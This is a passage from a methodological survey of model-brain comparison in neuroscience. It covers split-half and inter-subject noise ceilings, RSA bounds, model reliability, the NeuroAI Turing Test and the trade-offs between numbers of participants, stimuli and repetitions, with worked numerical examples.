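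Dividing by R instead of √R inflates a model's score most where the data are least reliable, because it multiplies the correct percentage by 1/√R. This factor is 1.15 at a reliability of 0.75 and 2.24 at a reliability of 0.20. Suppose a model reaches 70% of the ceiling in a brain region with a reliability of 0.75, and 40% in one with a reliability of 0.20. The mistake would raise these figures to 81% and 89%, and the model would seem to explain the noisier region better.

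The literature analysis by van Bree and colleagues suggests that this misreading is the most common interpretation of split-half ceilings. A published "percentage of the noise ceiling" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula from the methods section. If the paper also reports the reliability and the raw correlation, readers can calculate the correct figure with one line of arithmetic.

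A model can also correlate with one half of the data more strongly than the other half does, even when the analysis is correct. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.35 on a measure of ideology, while a language model correlated with one half at 0.47. The model had an advantage over the other half because its prediction carried no sampling noise. It was still below the ceiling for predicting one half, which is √0.35, or about 0.59.

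### Estimating the ceiling from other people

In many film and story recordings, each person watches or listens only once, so researchers treat other people's recordings as repeats. They usually fit and score an encoding model separately for each person, so the relevant ceiling is for a single recording. That ceiling is √(S / (S + N)), or 0.45 in the running example, regardless of how many people take part.

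A simple estimate of the noise ceiling is the correlation between one person's responses and the average of everyone else's. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses it for story listening. It divides the story into five consecutive segments, calculates the correlation for each voxel in each segment, and averages the results over segments and people. It later correctly squares the ceiling when expressing explained variance as a share of the maximum possible.

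This estimate is too low because the average of the others still contains noise. If twelve people have exactly the same signal, the expected correlation is:

√(S / (S + N)) × √(S / (S + N/11)) = 0.447 × 0.856 ≈ 0.38

Some researchers also include the person being compared in the average. That person's noise is then on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation to 0.52. The true ceiling of 0.45 lies between the two estimates. With only three people, the estimates would be 0.26 and 0.68, a range too wide to be much use.

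Another method predicts one person's responses from other people's with a regression, much as an encoding model predicts them from a network:

1. Choose one person as the target and a pool of other people.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts a voxel in the target from all the voxels of the people in the pool.
3. Correlate its predictions with the target's responses on held-out data.
4. Repeat with pools of different sizes, fit a curve of the form c × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) to the scores, and use c as the ceiling. Here n is the size of the pool, and τ sets how fast the curve levels off.

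If pools of two, four and six people give scores of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.38, the curve levels off at 0.40, the estimate for an unlimited number of people. The method is especially common in language research. All ten papers that Maier and colleagues list as using it study language, including the 2021 paper that introduced it. Martin Schrimpf led that 2021 paper and also co-wrote the one by Maier and colleagues, which finds serious problems with the method.

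With continuous recordings, the held-out data must be blocks of consecutive time points with gaps around them, for the same reason that *LibriBrain* holds out whole sessions. Filters that remove slow drifts spread information across time points, so they should run separately on the fitting and test data.

### When responses differ between trials or people

The estimates so far assume that the signal is the same in every trial, where a trial can be a repeat showing to the same person or a recording of another person. Maier and colleagues built a mathematical framework that drops this assumption. It treats the repeatable response in each trial as a weighted mixture of underlying signals, and the weights may differ between trials. For instance, a voxel may respond mostly to faces in one person, while the voxel at the same location in another person responds mostly to places.

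If a model's weights are fitted separately to each person, correlating one person's data with the average of the others gives a ceiling that is too low. Suppose a voxel has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and everyone shares only half of the signal variance. A model fitted to one person can in principle predict that person's whole signal and reach a correlation of √(1/2), or 0.71. The average over many other people contains only the shared half, so its correlation with that person's data is at most 0.50. A model that scores 0.60 would appear to reach 120% of the ceiling. Including the person in the average no longer gives an upper limit either, because with many people this estimate also falls to 0.50.

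The variance method counts real differences between trials as noise, but averaging responses over more trials reduces the resulting error. With the same numbers, the method gives 0.71 instead of 0.82 for three trials and 0.89 instead of 0.93 for twelve.

Predicting from other people can in theory avoid the bias, because a regression can recombine their signals in the proportions that suit the target, but in practice the regression has too many predictors. In the film dataset that the team used, the 296 voxels of the primary visual cortex from each of 15 other people make 4,440 predictors, but the recording has only 1,976 time points. The curve in the last step is a second problem because it assumes that the scores level off quickly. The paper suggests that these two problems may explain why models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

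The team compared its formulas with simulated data, for which the true ceiling is known, and with three real datasets:

- THINGS fMRI, with 12 showings of 100 pictures to one person and 1,049 voxels in the primary visual cortex
- a THINGS EEG dataset, with 80 showings of 200 pictures to one person
- fMRI recordings of 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock*

In the simulations, the estimators matched the formulas almost exactly. On the real recordings, the estimates rose and levelled off similarly as the number of trials grew. This is good evidence for the direction of the errors but weak evidence for their size, because many combinations of noise and individual differences would produce the same curves. The true ceiling for averaged responses could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. The paper includes no MEG data and no tests with language alone.

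The same bias may affect repeated recordings of one person, because responses change between sessions and as the person comes to recognise the images. Ceilings for the THINGS recordings could therefore also be somewhat low, though the error should be small with 12 or 80 showings.

Noise ceiling estimates can also be too high. If trials share noise, such as a slow drift within one run, the estimators count it as signal. In datasets with few stimuli, chance makes the estimated signal variance too large for some weak voxels and negative for others. Setting only the negative estimates to zero raises the average.

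The recommended choice depends on the type of score and on whether the signal is stable:

| Score computed on | Signal the same in every trial | Signal differs between trials or people |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged responses | Variance across trials: accurate with enough stimuli | Variance across trials: a lower limit |
| Single recordings | Correlation with the average of the others (lower limit) and with the average of everyone (upper limit) | The higher of correlation with the others and prediction from the others: a lower limit |

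The upper limit for a single recording also holds only if that recording is not much less noisy than the rest. Choosing the higher of two estimates for each voxel favours estimates that are high by chance, so researchers should use separate data to choose between them.

When only a lower limit on the noise ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting the brain score as an interval. It runs from the raw score, which would be correct if the ceiling were 1, to the raw score divided by the lower limit, with a maximum of 1. With a lower limit of 0.50, a raw correlation of 0.30 becomes "between 0.30 and 0.60". A raw correlation of 0.60 becomes "between 0.60 and 1", which is more accurate than reporting 120%. The intervals are wide, and many published rankings of models "relative to the ceiling" across datasets would probably no longer hold if scores were reported this way. Rankings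 within one dataset are safer, at least for a single voxel, because every model's score is divided by the same number.

In this framework, the true ceiling includes everything repeatable in a person's response, even what is specific to that person. For claims that a model is brain-like in general, the paper suggests counting only the signals that most people share, which would lower the true ceiling.

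### Upper and lower bounds in RSA

In representational similarity analysis, a model's score is usually the average of its correlations with each person's dissimilarity matrix, as in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. No single matrix can fit everyone perfectly, because people differ and their recordings are noisy, so the score has a ceiling. Schütt and colleagues describe two bounds on the score that the true model would get.

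To estimate the upper bound, researchers find the matrix that best fits everyone's matrices on average. With ordinary correlations, this is the average of those matrices after each has been put on the same scale. No model can score higher than this matrix on these people's data. The bound somewhat overestimates the true model's score because the matrix also fits the noise in this group's data.

To estimate the lower bound, researchers leave out one person, find the matrix that best fits the rest, and correlate it with that person's matrix. They repeat this for everyone and average the correlations. The result is somewhat too low because a matrix built from a few noisy recordings is a poor estimate of the true one.

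Suppose half of the variance in each person's matrix is common to everyone and half is individual or noise. The true model would then score 0.71. The bounds depend on the number of people:

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With three people, as in THINGS fMRI, a model could score 0.60, above the lower bound, and still miss much of the structure the participants share. Schütt and colleagues therefore say only that if a model is not significantly below the ceiling, the data can't reject it. More data might reveal its shortcomings.

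In RSA, the upper bound remains valid when people differ, because the model predicts the same matrix for everyone. Individual differences do invalidate the bound for encoding models, which make a separate prediction for each person.

Researchers use the bounds in different ways. *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset* calculates both for a small sphere of tissue around every voxel in ten people, producing a map of where the data are reliable. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* also tests whether the ceiling in a region is above zero. If it isn't, a low model score there is uninformative. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the lower bound next to the scores instead of dividing them by it, so readers can see the raw correlations.

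These bounds apply when researchers compare a model with one person at a time. If they compare it with the group's average matrix, the ceiling is much higher. In the example with ten people, it is √(1 / (1 + 1/10)), or 0.95, instead of 0.71. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* estimates this kind of ceiling by splitting the participants into random halves 100 times, correlating the two halves' average matrices, and taking the square root of the Spearman-Brown-corrected correlation.

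### The ceilings of the THINGS brain recordings

Hebart and colleagues estimated ceilings from the test pictures, which each participant saw twelve times. The explainable variance in the averaged responses reached as high as 80% in fMRI, with the highest values in early visual cortex, and 70% in MEG. The highest possible correlations are the square roots of these shares, 0.89 and 0.84.

The same formula can be used to estimate the ceiling for a single showing. If 80% of the variance is signal after twelve showings, then N/12 is a quarter of S, so the noise variance N is three times the signal variance S. A single showing would therefore be 25% signal, with a ceiling of 0.50. For MEG, the same calculation gives 16% signal and a ceiling of 0.40. These figures apply only to the best voxels and sensors. Hebart and colleagues report that single-trial ceilings also varied more between participants,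 and that two of the three fMRI participants and two of the four MEG participants had especially good data.

Most THINGS pictures appeared only once, so researchers have to use the ceiling that matches the pictures they score on. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.45 with the averaged responses to the test pictures in one of the best voxels. That is 50% of the correct ceiling of 0.89, but dividing by the single-showing ceiling would give 90%. To help users avoid this mistake, Hebart and colleagues published the fMRI ceilings for every voxel and participant and for different numbers of averaged trials.

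Dividing each voxel's raw correlation by its own ceiling makes brain scores unreliable in voxels with little signal. A chance error of 0.05 in the raw correlation changes the brain score by 0.50 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.10, compared with less than 0.06 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.89. A study that averages brain scores over the whole brain should therefore exclude voxels with very low ceilings, choose the cut-off before comparing models, and report how many voxels remain.

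### When the model is unreliable too

A trained network gives the same output for the same picture, so its predictions seem to be free of noise. But training usually starts from random values, and two training runs of the same network can produce somewhat different results. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, argue that the ceiling should take this into account:

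highest observable correlation = √(human reliability × model reliability)

Model reliability here is the correlation between the predictions or activations of separate training runs. For example, in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained a small module on top of each of six vision networks to predict 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They trained the module ten times per network, with different random starting values and image orders.

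The ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.50. The Spearman-Brown correction raises this to 0.67, and the square root gives a human ceiling of 0.82. Predictions from different runs of the same network correlated at between 0.81 and 0.91, which lowers the reachable correlation to between 0.74 and 0.78:

| Network | Correlation with ratings | Model reliability | Share of human ceiling | Share of combined ceiling |
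|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.91 | 76% | 79% |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 66% | 73% |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 62% | 65% |

VGG16 gains the most from the combined ceiling because it is the least stable of the three networks. This calls for caution because a network should not look more human-like merely because its training gives inconsistent results. ResNet152 is very stable but predicts the ratings worse than the other two, so stability alone does not show that a network matches people.

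The human ceiling is the right reference for a claim about one released model with fixed weights, because its predictions don't vary. For a claim about an architecture or training method, a single run is only a sample, and the combined ceiling shows what to expect from it. Averaging the predictions of several runs is often better than either correction. By the general Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of an average of k runs is kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single run. For VGG16, averaging ten runs raises the reliability from 0.81 to 0.98 and the combined ceiling from 0.74 to 0.81, almost the full human ceiling.

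The same relationship can rule out noise as the cause of a low score. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compares how irrelevant text changes different language models' answers to the same questions. On one benchmark, the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so the models really differed in which questions the text affected.

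Chen and Bonner applied this reasoning to image networks trained from different random starts and to fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They split the responses into dimensions, ordered by the variance each explains. The similarity between networks and brains fell rapidly after the largest dimensions, although many of the smaller ones were reliable in both. Noise can't explain the mismatch in those smaller dimensions, and a single score dominated by the largest ones would hide it.

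## Differences between people and the person-to-person standard

Recordings from the same brain area in two people shown the same stimulus would differ even without noise. Aran Nayebi, who co-wrote the proposal for a NeuroAI Turing Test, made this point to Middlebrooks (2025) in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*. A model therefore can't match everyone perfectly, and a claim that it is human-like needs some measure of how closely people match each other.

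### Why people's data differ

Some differences between people are anatomical. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that one person can have up to twice as many neurons as another in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Even the number of distinct functional areas can vary, so the neurons in two brains can't be matched one to one.

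Areas with the same function also respond somewhat differently from person to person. According to *MindAligner* (2025), these differences are smaller in early visual areas, which process lines and textures, than in the higher areas that respond to faces, places or bodies. The brain data used to test a model of early vision therefore vary less between people than the data used to test a model of object recognition.

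People also differ in strategy, experience and attention. In the earlier examples, one participant arranged pictures by shape while the others used categories, and a drowsy participant missed more than a thousand trials. Experience matters most in complex tasks. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026) used about 15 hours of fMRI from each of five people playing *Super Mario Bros.* Two played video games regularly, and a third had practised a similar game for more than ten hours in an earlier experiment. The paper also cites a study of that similar game, in which networks trained to imitate one player's moves predicted that player's brain activity better than networks trained on another player's moves.

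Paugam and colleagues mapped how well each network predicted each part of each player's brain. Maps of different networks for the same player correlated at 0.97 on average, while maps of the same network for different players correlated at 0.62. Where a network scored well therefore depended much more on the player than on the network. Some of the difference between players probably reflects data quality, because noise lowers the score of any region it affects. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) describes a milder version of the same pattern in the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which scores varied among the eight participants but the best-predicted regions were roughly the same.

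### Aligning data across people

Most studies first align people's brains by anatomy. Software matches the folds of each person's cortex to a template, so that each position refers to roughly the same place in everyone. The same function can still lie at different positions in different people. Suppose a small face-selective patch lies at position 1 in one person and at position 2 in another. Averaging their data gives a half-strength response at both positions, a pattern that neither person has.

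Localisers reduce this problem by finding each region in each person. Paugam and colleagues had localiser data for only three of the five players and applied one player's regions to the other two. For those two players, a score for the face region may partly reflect neighbouring tissue.

Functional alignment matches people's brains by their responses. One way is to predict one person's voxel responses from another's by regression, which researchers also do to estimate noise ceilings. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026) describes the main difficulty as matching function while preserving anatomy. A very flexible method could pair two voxels in unrelated areas because their responses happen to be similar. The paper's method includes the shape of the cortex in the matching to limit this.

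Thobani and colleagues looked for a mapping between people's brains with the right amount of flexibility. A good mapping should predict an area's responses from the same area in another person and still distinguish between different areas. They compared several mappings on seven visual areas in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Ridge regression did best on both criteria, and a method that pairs individual voxels did badly on both. They had only 1,000 pictures per person, too few to test a more flexible mapping such as a neural network.

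They argue that researchers should compare a model with a brain using the same kind of mapping needed to compare one brain with another, and should map in both directions. When they predicted brain responses from models, the models had similar scores. When they predicted the models' activations from brain responses, the scores differed more, because a model scores lower in this direction if it has features that the brain data can't predict. A model may also score lower for features that the brain has but fMRI is too coarse to record.

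Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no such mapping. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) uses it to find where in the brain the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset organise pictures similarly. The similarity covered the visual cortex and extended into higher association areas, but was weaker in prefrontal regions.

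### Two questions with different limits

A researcher may want to know whether a model can predict one person's repeatable responses or captures what people have in common. Feather and colleagues suggest that matching the individual may matter more for a brain-computer interface. A claim that a model is human-like usually concerns what people have in common.

Suppose that, in each person's averaged responses, 40% of the variance is common to everyone, 40% is repeatable but individual, and 20% is noise. If a model's predictions correlate with one person's data at 0.55, that score looks very different against different references:

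| Reference | Its correlation with the person's data | The model's 0.55 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything repeatable in this person (within-person ceiling) | √0.80 = 0.89 | 61% |
| Everything that people share | √0.40 = 0.63 | 87% |
| One other person's data at the same location | 0.40 | 138% |

All three percentages are correct. The model misses much of this person's signal, captures most of the signal that people share, and predicts this person's data better than another person's raw data do.

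Averaging across people makes the target mostly reflect what they share. With eight people, the individual and noise variance falls from 60% to 7.5% of the original total, and the shared part makes up 0.40 / 0.475, or 84%, of what remains. A model could then correlate with the group average at 0.92 without predicting any differences between people. Such a correlation can support a claim about what people share, but not about any one person.

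Fitting an encoding model to each person separately means that the regression weights can capture individual differences. A high score then shows that the network's features are rich enough to describe that person, but the information specific to that person comes from their own data.

### How the NeuroAI Turing Test works

Feather and colleagues turn the comparison with other people into a formal test. It works with any measure of distance or similarity M, such as a regression score or RSA. With Xᵢ as person i's responses and X_m as the model's, the procedure is:

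1. Compute M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of people. This gives the set of person-to-person distances.
2. Compute M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every person. This gives the set of model-to-person distances.
3. Compare the two sets with a two-sample test that assumes no particular distribution, such as a rank-sum or permutation test.
4. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference, and if the mean or median shows that the model's distances are not systematically larger.

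With eight people there are 28 pairs of people and eight model-to-person distances. A regression score depends on which person's data predict the other's, so it gives 56 person-to-person values. The complete test also covers behaviour, but Feather and colleagues accept separate tests of single brain regions as a step towards it.

Noise lowers the person-to-person scores more than the model's, because another person's recording is noisy while a network's activations are not. The test therefore needs a correction. For a regression score, researchers split the trials into halves, fit the mapping on one half, and correlate its predictions with the other half of the target person's data. They then calculate:

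corrected score = correlation / √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of the target's data)

The reliability of the predictions is the correlation between predictions from the two halves. Suppose another person's data predict the target with a correlation of 0.30, and the predictions and the target each have a reliability of 0.60. The corrected score is 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.50. A network whose predictions have a reliability of 0.90 would need a raw correlation of 0.37 to get the same corrected score.

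The published formula also applies the Spearman-Brown correction to both reliabilities. The corrected values estimate the reliability of the full set of trials, but the correlation in the numerator comes from half the trials, so the formula corrects too little for noise. In the example, another person's score becomes 0.40 and the network's becomes 0.44, although the two are equally good. This advantage for the network shrinks as the data become more reliable. The test should use the uncorrected half-data reliabilities. It should also leave out voxels so noisy that their two halves of data barely correlate, because the derivation assumes strong correlations.

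### Where models come close

The claim that models reach about 90% of the between-individual level combines results from several earlier studies, many of them on animals:

| Recordings | Species | Best models compared with other individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex, pictures of objects | Macaque monkeys | About 90% |
| fMRI, natural images | Humans | About 90% |
| Visual cortex | Mice | Nearly 90% |
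| Entorhinal cortex, involved in navigation | Mice and rats | Close |
| Frontal cortex, predicting what happens next in a scene | Macaque monkeys | Far below |
| fMRI, sounds | Humans | Clearly below |
| Language areas | Humans | Below |

Only one of the four favourable results is based on data from people, and it concerns still images. The percentages are ratios of average scores, not outcomes of the two-sample test, and the studies behind them used different methods. The results support the view that common vision benchmarks can no longer distinguish well between good models, but they are poor evidence that any model sees as people do.

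### Is the test too easy?

The test treats the absence of a significant difference as a pass, so models pass more easily in small studies. With three people, as in THINGS fMRI, and a symmetrical measure such as RSA, there are three person-to-person distances and three model-to-person distances. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger than any between people, a rank-sum test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and a two-sided one of 0.10. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so no model can fail the significance test, however bad it is. The verdict then depends entirely on the difference in means or medians, for which Feather and colleagues set no limit.

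More people can reverse a verdict. Suppose people resemble each other at 0.50 on average and the model resembles them at 0.45. For each person, take the average similarity to the others minus the similarity to the model, and let these differences have a standard deviation of 0.08:

- With 8 people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.02 to 0.12. The model passes, although it could be almost a quarter below the human level.
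- With 30 people, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08. The same model fails.

It is safer to decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as human-like, and to accept the model only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.05, the model would fail in both studies.

The pairs also overlap, since each person appears in several of them. Höfling and colleagues sampled 50 pairs from ten people but estimated the uncertainty as if they had only 10 independent observations. This makes the standard error 2.2 times as large as it would be with 50. An ordinary two-sample test doesn't account for the overlap, so its p-values are unreliable even with a larger group.

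Poor agreement between people also lowers the standard. When Höfling and colleagues analysed brain responses to film clips, one version of V-JEPA 2 had similar RSA scores in V1, the first visual area of the cortex (0.22), and V6, which is further along the visual pathway (0.20). The score between two people was about 0.39 in V1 but only 0.23 in V6. The model therefore reached 57% of the person-to-person level in V1 and 86% in V6, mostly because people agreed less in V6.

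Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the datasets. Limited data make people look less alike than they are, so the measured standard is a lower bound. They recommend measuring how agreement grows with more stimuli, repetitions or recorded neurons. If it keeps rising, the field needs more data, and if it levels off, the remaining differences are real. In mice, for example, a larger set of stimuli increased the agreement between animals. The advice is sound, but it makes a model's pass on existing data provisional until someone has checked whether agreement has levelled off.

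Better data would not remove another weakness. Feather and colleagues say that a model may beat the person-to-person score because it resembles an average brain, much as the average of many guesses can beat a single guess. In the example with 40% shared and 40% individual variance, the noise-corrected correlation between two people is 0.50. A model that captures only half of the shared variance, and nothing else, also scores 0.50. It ties with another person because that person's individual responses count against them, even though the model misses half of what everyone has in common. (A regression on many voxels can filter out some of the individual part, which raises the person-to-person score.)

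Comparing each person with the average of the others, rather than with one other person, makes the test harder. Höfling and colleagues computed both references and found that the one based on the average was substantially higher. They suggest that it may be a more meaningful target because noise in single recordings affects it less. In the example, the average of many people would correlate with a person's data at 0.63 before noise correction, and the half-complete model would reach only 71% of that value.

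### Is it too strict?

The opposite objection is that no model could meet the standard for complex abilities, because people differ widely in them and use different strategies. Feather and colleagues reply that models already largely match individuals on some recordings and are improving quickly elsewhere. They also consider failures useful because they show which datasets can still guide better models. Where strategies vary, they recommend using measures that extract what individuals share rather than abandoning the comparison.

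Their examples of near-success are the first 200 milliseconds of responses in monkey visual cortex, mouse visual cortex, and rodent entorhinal cortex. None of these examples comes from humans or involves language or reasoning, so they do little to show that models can meet the standard for the abilities in dispute. The stronger half of the answer is that a standard no model meets can still measure progress, as long as people meet it.

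Feather and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the standard for models meant to explain why individuals differ. If researchers train the same network from several random starts and treat each copy as an individual, the copies should differ from each other about as much as people do. A single released model can't meet this requirement because there are no copies from other random starts to compare it with.

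### Which response patterns other brains recover

A person-to-person score measures how well one brain predicts another, but doesn't show which parts of the response it predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, May 2026) separates these parts. It uses the 515 pictures that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at least three times, and responses in the visual areas from V1 to hV4.

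A response dimension here is a pattern across voxels, for instance one group of voxels going up while another goes down. The method has four steps:

1. Split the target person's repeated trials into halves and predict one half from the other. Patterns that recur in these predictions across many random splits form the reference, and each gets a weight w for how consistently it recurs.
2. Predict the target's responses from another person's brain or from a network.
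3. For each reference pattern, calculate its coverage c, the extent to which it lies within the range of patterns that the predictions can produce. The value is 1 if it lies there completely and 0 if not at all.
4. Average the coverage over the k most consistent patterns, weighted by w: Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose three patterns have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Another person's brain covers them at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which gives a weighted average of 0.92. A network covers them at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.20, which gives 0.74. Both recover the dominant pattern, but the network misses much of the rest. Plotting this average for different values of k gives the recovery profile.

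In the real data, three patterns accounted for 89% of the weight on average. Data from other people's brains captured 0.96 of the leading pattern and 0.87 of the top ten, so most of what was repeatable in one person's early visual areas could also be recovered from someone else's.

Nakamura and colleagues then compared four networks trained on photographs with untrained copies that had random weights. In 29 cases, a trained network and its untrained copy predicted the same brain area almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. The trained networks' coverage was still higher by 0.149 on average. To judge the size of such gaps, they looked at pairs of human brains that also predicted a target about equally well. Only a tenth of the human pairs differed in coverage by more than 0.035, whereas 23 of the 29 network pairs did, and the trained network had the higher coverage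 in 21 of those 23.

This is strong evidence that networks with equal prediction scores can still differ greatly, because random splits, different random weights and a fixed number of dimensions did not remove the gap between trained and untrained networks. When M is a single prediction score, both networks could therefore pass or fail the NeuroAI Turing Test together, even though one recovers much more of what human brains share.

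High coverage means that the predictions can contain a pattern, but they may not contain it for the right pictures, so researchers need to report coverage alongside accuracy. The method requires repeated trials, and Nakamura and colleagues tested it only on early and intermediate visual areas, where people differ least. They don't interpret individual patterns, and they caution that high coverage does not make a whole model brain-like.

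### Whom "human" covers

Every person-to-person standard depends on who took part. The eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset were young adults selected for good recordings. The *Super Mario* study covers two women and three men. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used fMRI from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, all in English. These are among the largest public datasets in recording time per person, though this does not mean they cover many kinds of people.

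Small groups allow only weak conclusions about a population. If all eight participants in a study show an effect, the share of people who show it could still be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. If the study has only three participants and all show the effect, the share could be as low as 37%. These calculations assume a random sample, which the participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset were not.

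Researchers can also select participants after the recordings are made. Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain activity badly, to see whether the models' language skills would suffer. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, the training clearly lowered the brain score for six of the eight participants, and the comparison of language skills included only the models for those six. This selection suits their question, because a model whose brain score hasn't fallen can't show how a fall affects language skills. But because the six were chosen by their results, the finding should not be taken to apply to all eight.

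Age, language and culture probably affect some measurements more than others. Responses to edges in early visual cortex may vary little between countries. Judgments of which object is the odd one out depend on what people know and use, and reading times depend on the language and how well the person reads it. A model that matches readers of English may not match readers of Chinese, and researchers can't detect this from the English data.

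The choice of participants also changes the standard. People of similar age and background may resemble each other more than people in a mixed group do, which makes the test harder to pass. A more varied group could lower the person-to-person score, and an unchanged model could then pass unless its own score fell just as much. Studies should therefore report scores for each person and each subgroup, along with participants' ages, first languages, countries and relevant experience. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, an accurate claim would be that a model predicts the visual responses of eight carefully selected young adults to photographs.

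## Dividing a budget between people, stimuli and repetitions

A laboratory can spend its scanner hours on more people, more pictures or more showings of each picture. At the THINGS pace of one picture every 4.5 seconds, an hour of fMRI fits 800 showings, so 100 hours of recording fit 80,000:

people × pictures per person × showings per picture = 80,000

When the total scanning time is fixed, increasing the number of people, stimuli or repetitions means reducing at least one of the other two. At US university rates for 3-tesla scanners, the 100 hours cost between $42,500 and $83,800, however the laboratory divides them.

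### Three people or fifty

Suppose the laboratory records either three people for about 33 hours each or fifty people for two hours each.

| People | Showings per picture | Pictures per person | Extra error from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 26,667 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 8,889 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 12 | 2,222 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 3 | 533 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 12 | 133 | 2.60 |

The last column estimates how much worse an encoding model predicts new pictures because its weights come from limited, noisy data. For ordinary regression, this is roughly:

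extra error = (U + N/n) × p / (m − p − 1)

Here N is the noise variance of a single showing, n the number of showings, m the number of pictures, p the number of features, and U the signal variance that the features can't explain. The table uses the voxel from the noise ceiling examples, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, and a hypothetical network with 100 features that could explain half of the signal variance.

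With perfect weights, this network would explain a variance of 0.5. The loss is only 0.02 with three people and one showing per picture, but 0.30 with fifty people. In the last row, the fitting error is larger than the signal. A ridge penalty would prevent such extreme predictions, but mostly by shrinking them towards zero. Real networks often have thousands of features, which makes two hours per person even less adequate.

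For fitting a model, showing many pictures once each is better than showing fewer pictures several times. Repeats reduce the noise in each response, but every repeat takes the place of a new picture, and new pictures average out noise just as well. New pictures also separate features that tend to occur together. With too few pictures, for example, researchers can easily mistake a neuron that responds to yellow for one that responds to bananas (Naselaris, Allen and Kay, *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*).

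The laboratory needs to repeat at least some test pictures to estimate a within-person ceiling. Suppose it reserves 1,200 showings per person for testing, and a model's true brain score is 0.71. The standard error of the measured score is about 0.06 with either 1,200 pictures shown once or 400 shown three times, and about 0.07 with 100 shown twelve times. Repeats hardly change the precision of the brain score because they raise the ceiling and the raw correlation together. Showing 400 pictures three times is a good compromise, since it allows a ceiling estimate and still covers a wide range of pictures. With fifty people, however, this test would use 1,200 of each person's 1,600 showings.

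Representational similarity analysis (RSA) suits the larger group better because plain RSA has no weights to fit, and a hundred pictures already give 4,950 pairs to compare. Repeats are more valuable for RSA because noise makes the brain's responses to two pictures look more different than they are. Researchers can remove this bias by combining estimates of the difference from separate runs, which requires showing each picture at least twice.

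For a claim about people in general, the larger group has a clear advantage. If a laboratory records K people for H hours in total, the variance of their average score is approximately:

B/K + W/H

B is the variance of true scores between people, and W is the error variance of a score based on one hour of data. With 100 hours in total, the second term is the same whether the hours are split among three people or fifty, so only the number of people affects the standard error. If the standard deviation is 0.10 for true scores and 0.20 for the error from one hour of data, the standard error is 0.06 with three people and 0.02 with fifty. The formula assumes that the two hours per person in the larger design are enough to compute a meaningful score, which is often false for encoding models.

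Each new person also needs an anatomical scan and perhaps localisers. If these take an hour per person, they would use three of the 100 hours in the small study and 50 in the large one.

### The case for studying a few people deeply

Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that each person in a deep study is a complete replication of the experiment. Suppose researchers test three people separately to see whether one model beats another, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test. If the tests are independent, the chance of three false alarms is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three consistent results can therefore be strong evidence that an effect exists.

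Smith and Little also show how averaging can hide an effect. They simulated an experiment with four people, each of whom gave 400 reaction times in every condition. Testing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A standard group test did about as well if all four had the effect, but its detection rate fell to about 30% once someone lacked it. Averaging is especially harmful when, as in this simulation, people either have the effect or do not.

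Naselaris and colleagues make a related argument about brain recordings. Analysing each person separately avoids the blurring caused by averaging different brains. Major features of the visual system, such as its map of the visual field and its face-selective areas, are also similar across people and many species. A complete model of one person's visual system would therefore probably apply to most others, and checking it in a second or third person would take much less data than building it.

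Naselaris and two colleagues explain the design of the Natural Scenes Dataset, which all three helped create. They wanted tens of thousands of pictures because deep learning methods usually need that many, and ended up with about 73,000. Showing each picture three times let researchers study memory and remove noise. They recruited eight people mainly because showing all the pictures to one person would have taken eight years. They suspect that a year of regular scanning is already close to what most people can tolerate.

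Testing eight people gives some protection against chance findings. If an effect goes in the same direction in all eight, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. If only six agree, the p-value is 0.29, which is little evidence of a consistent direction.

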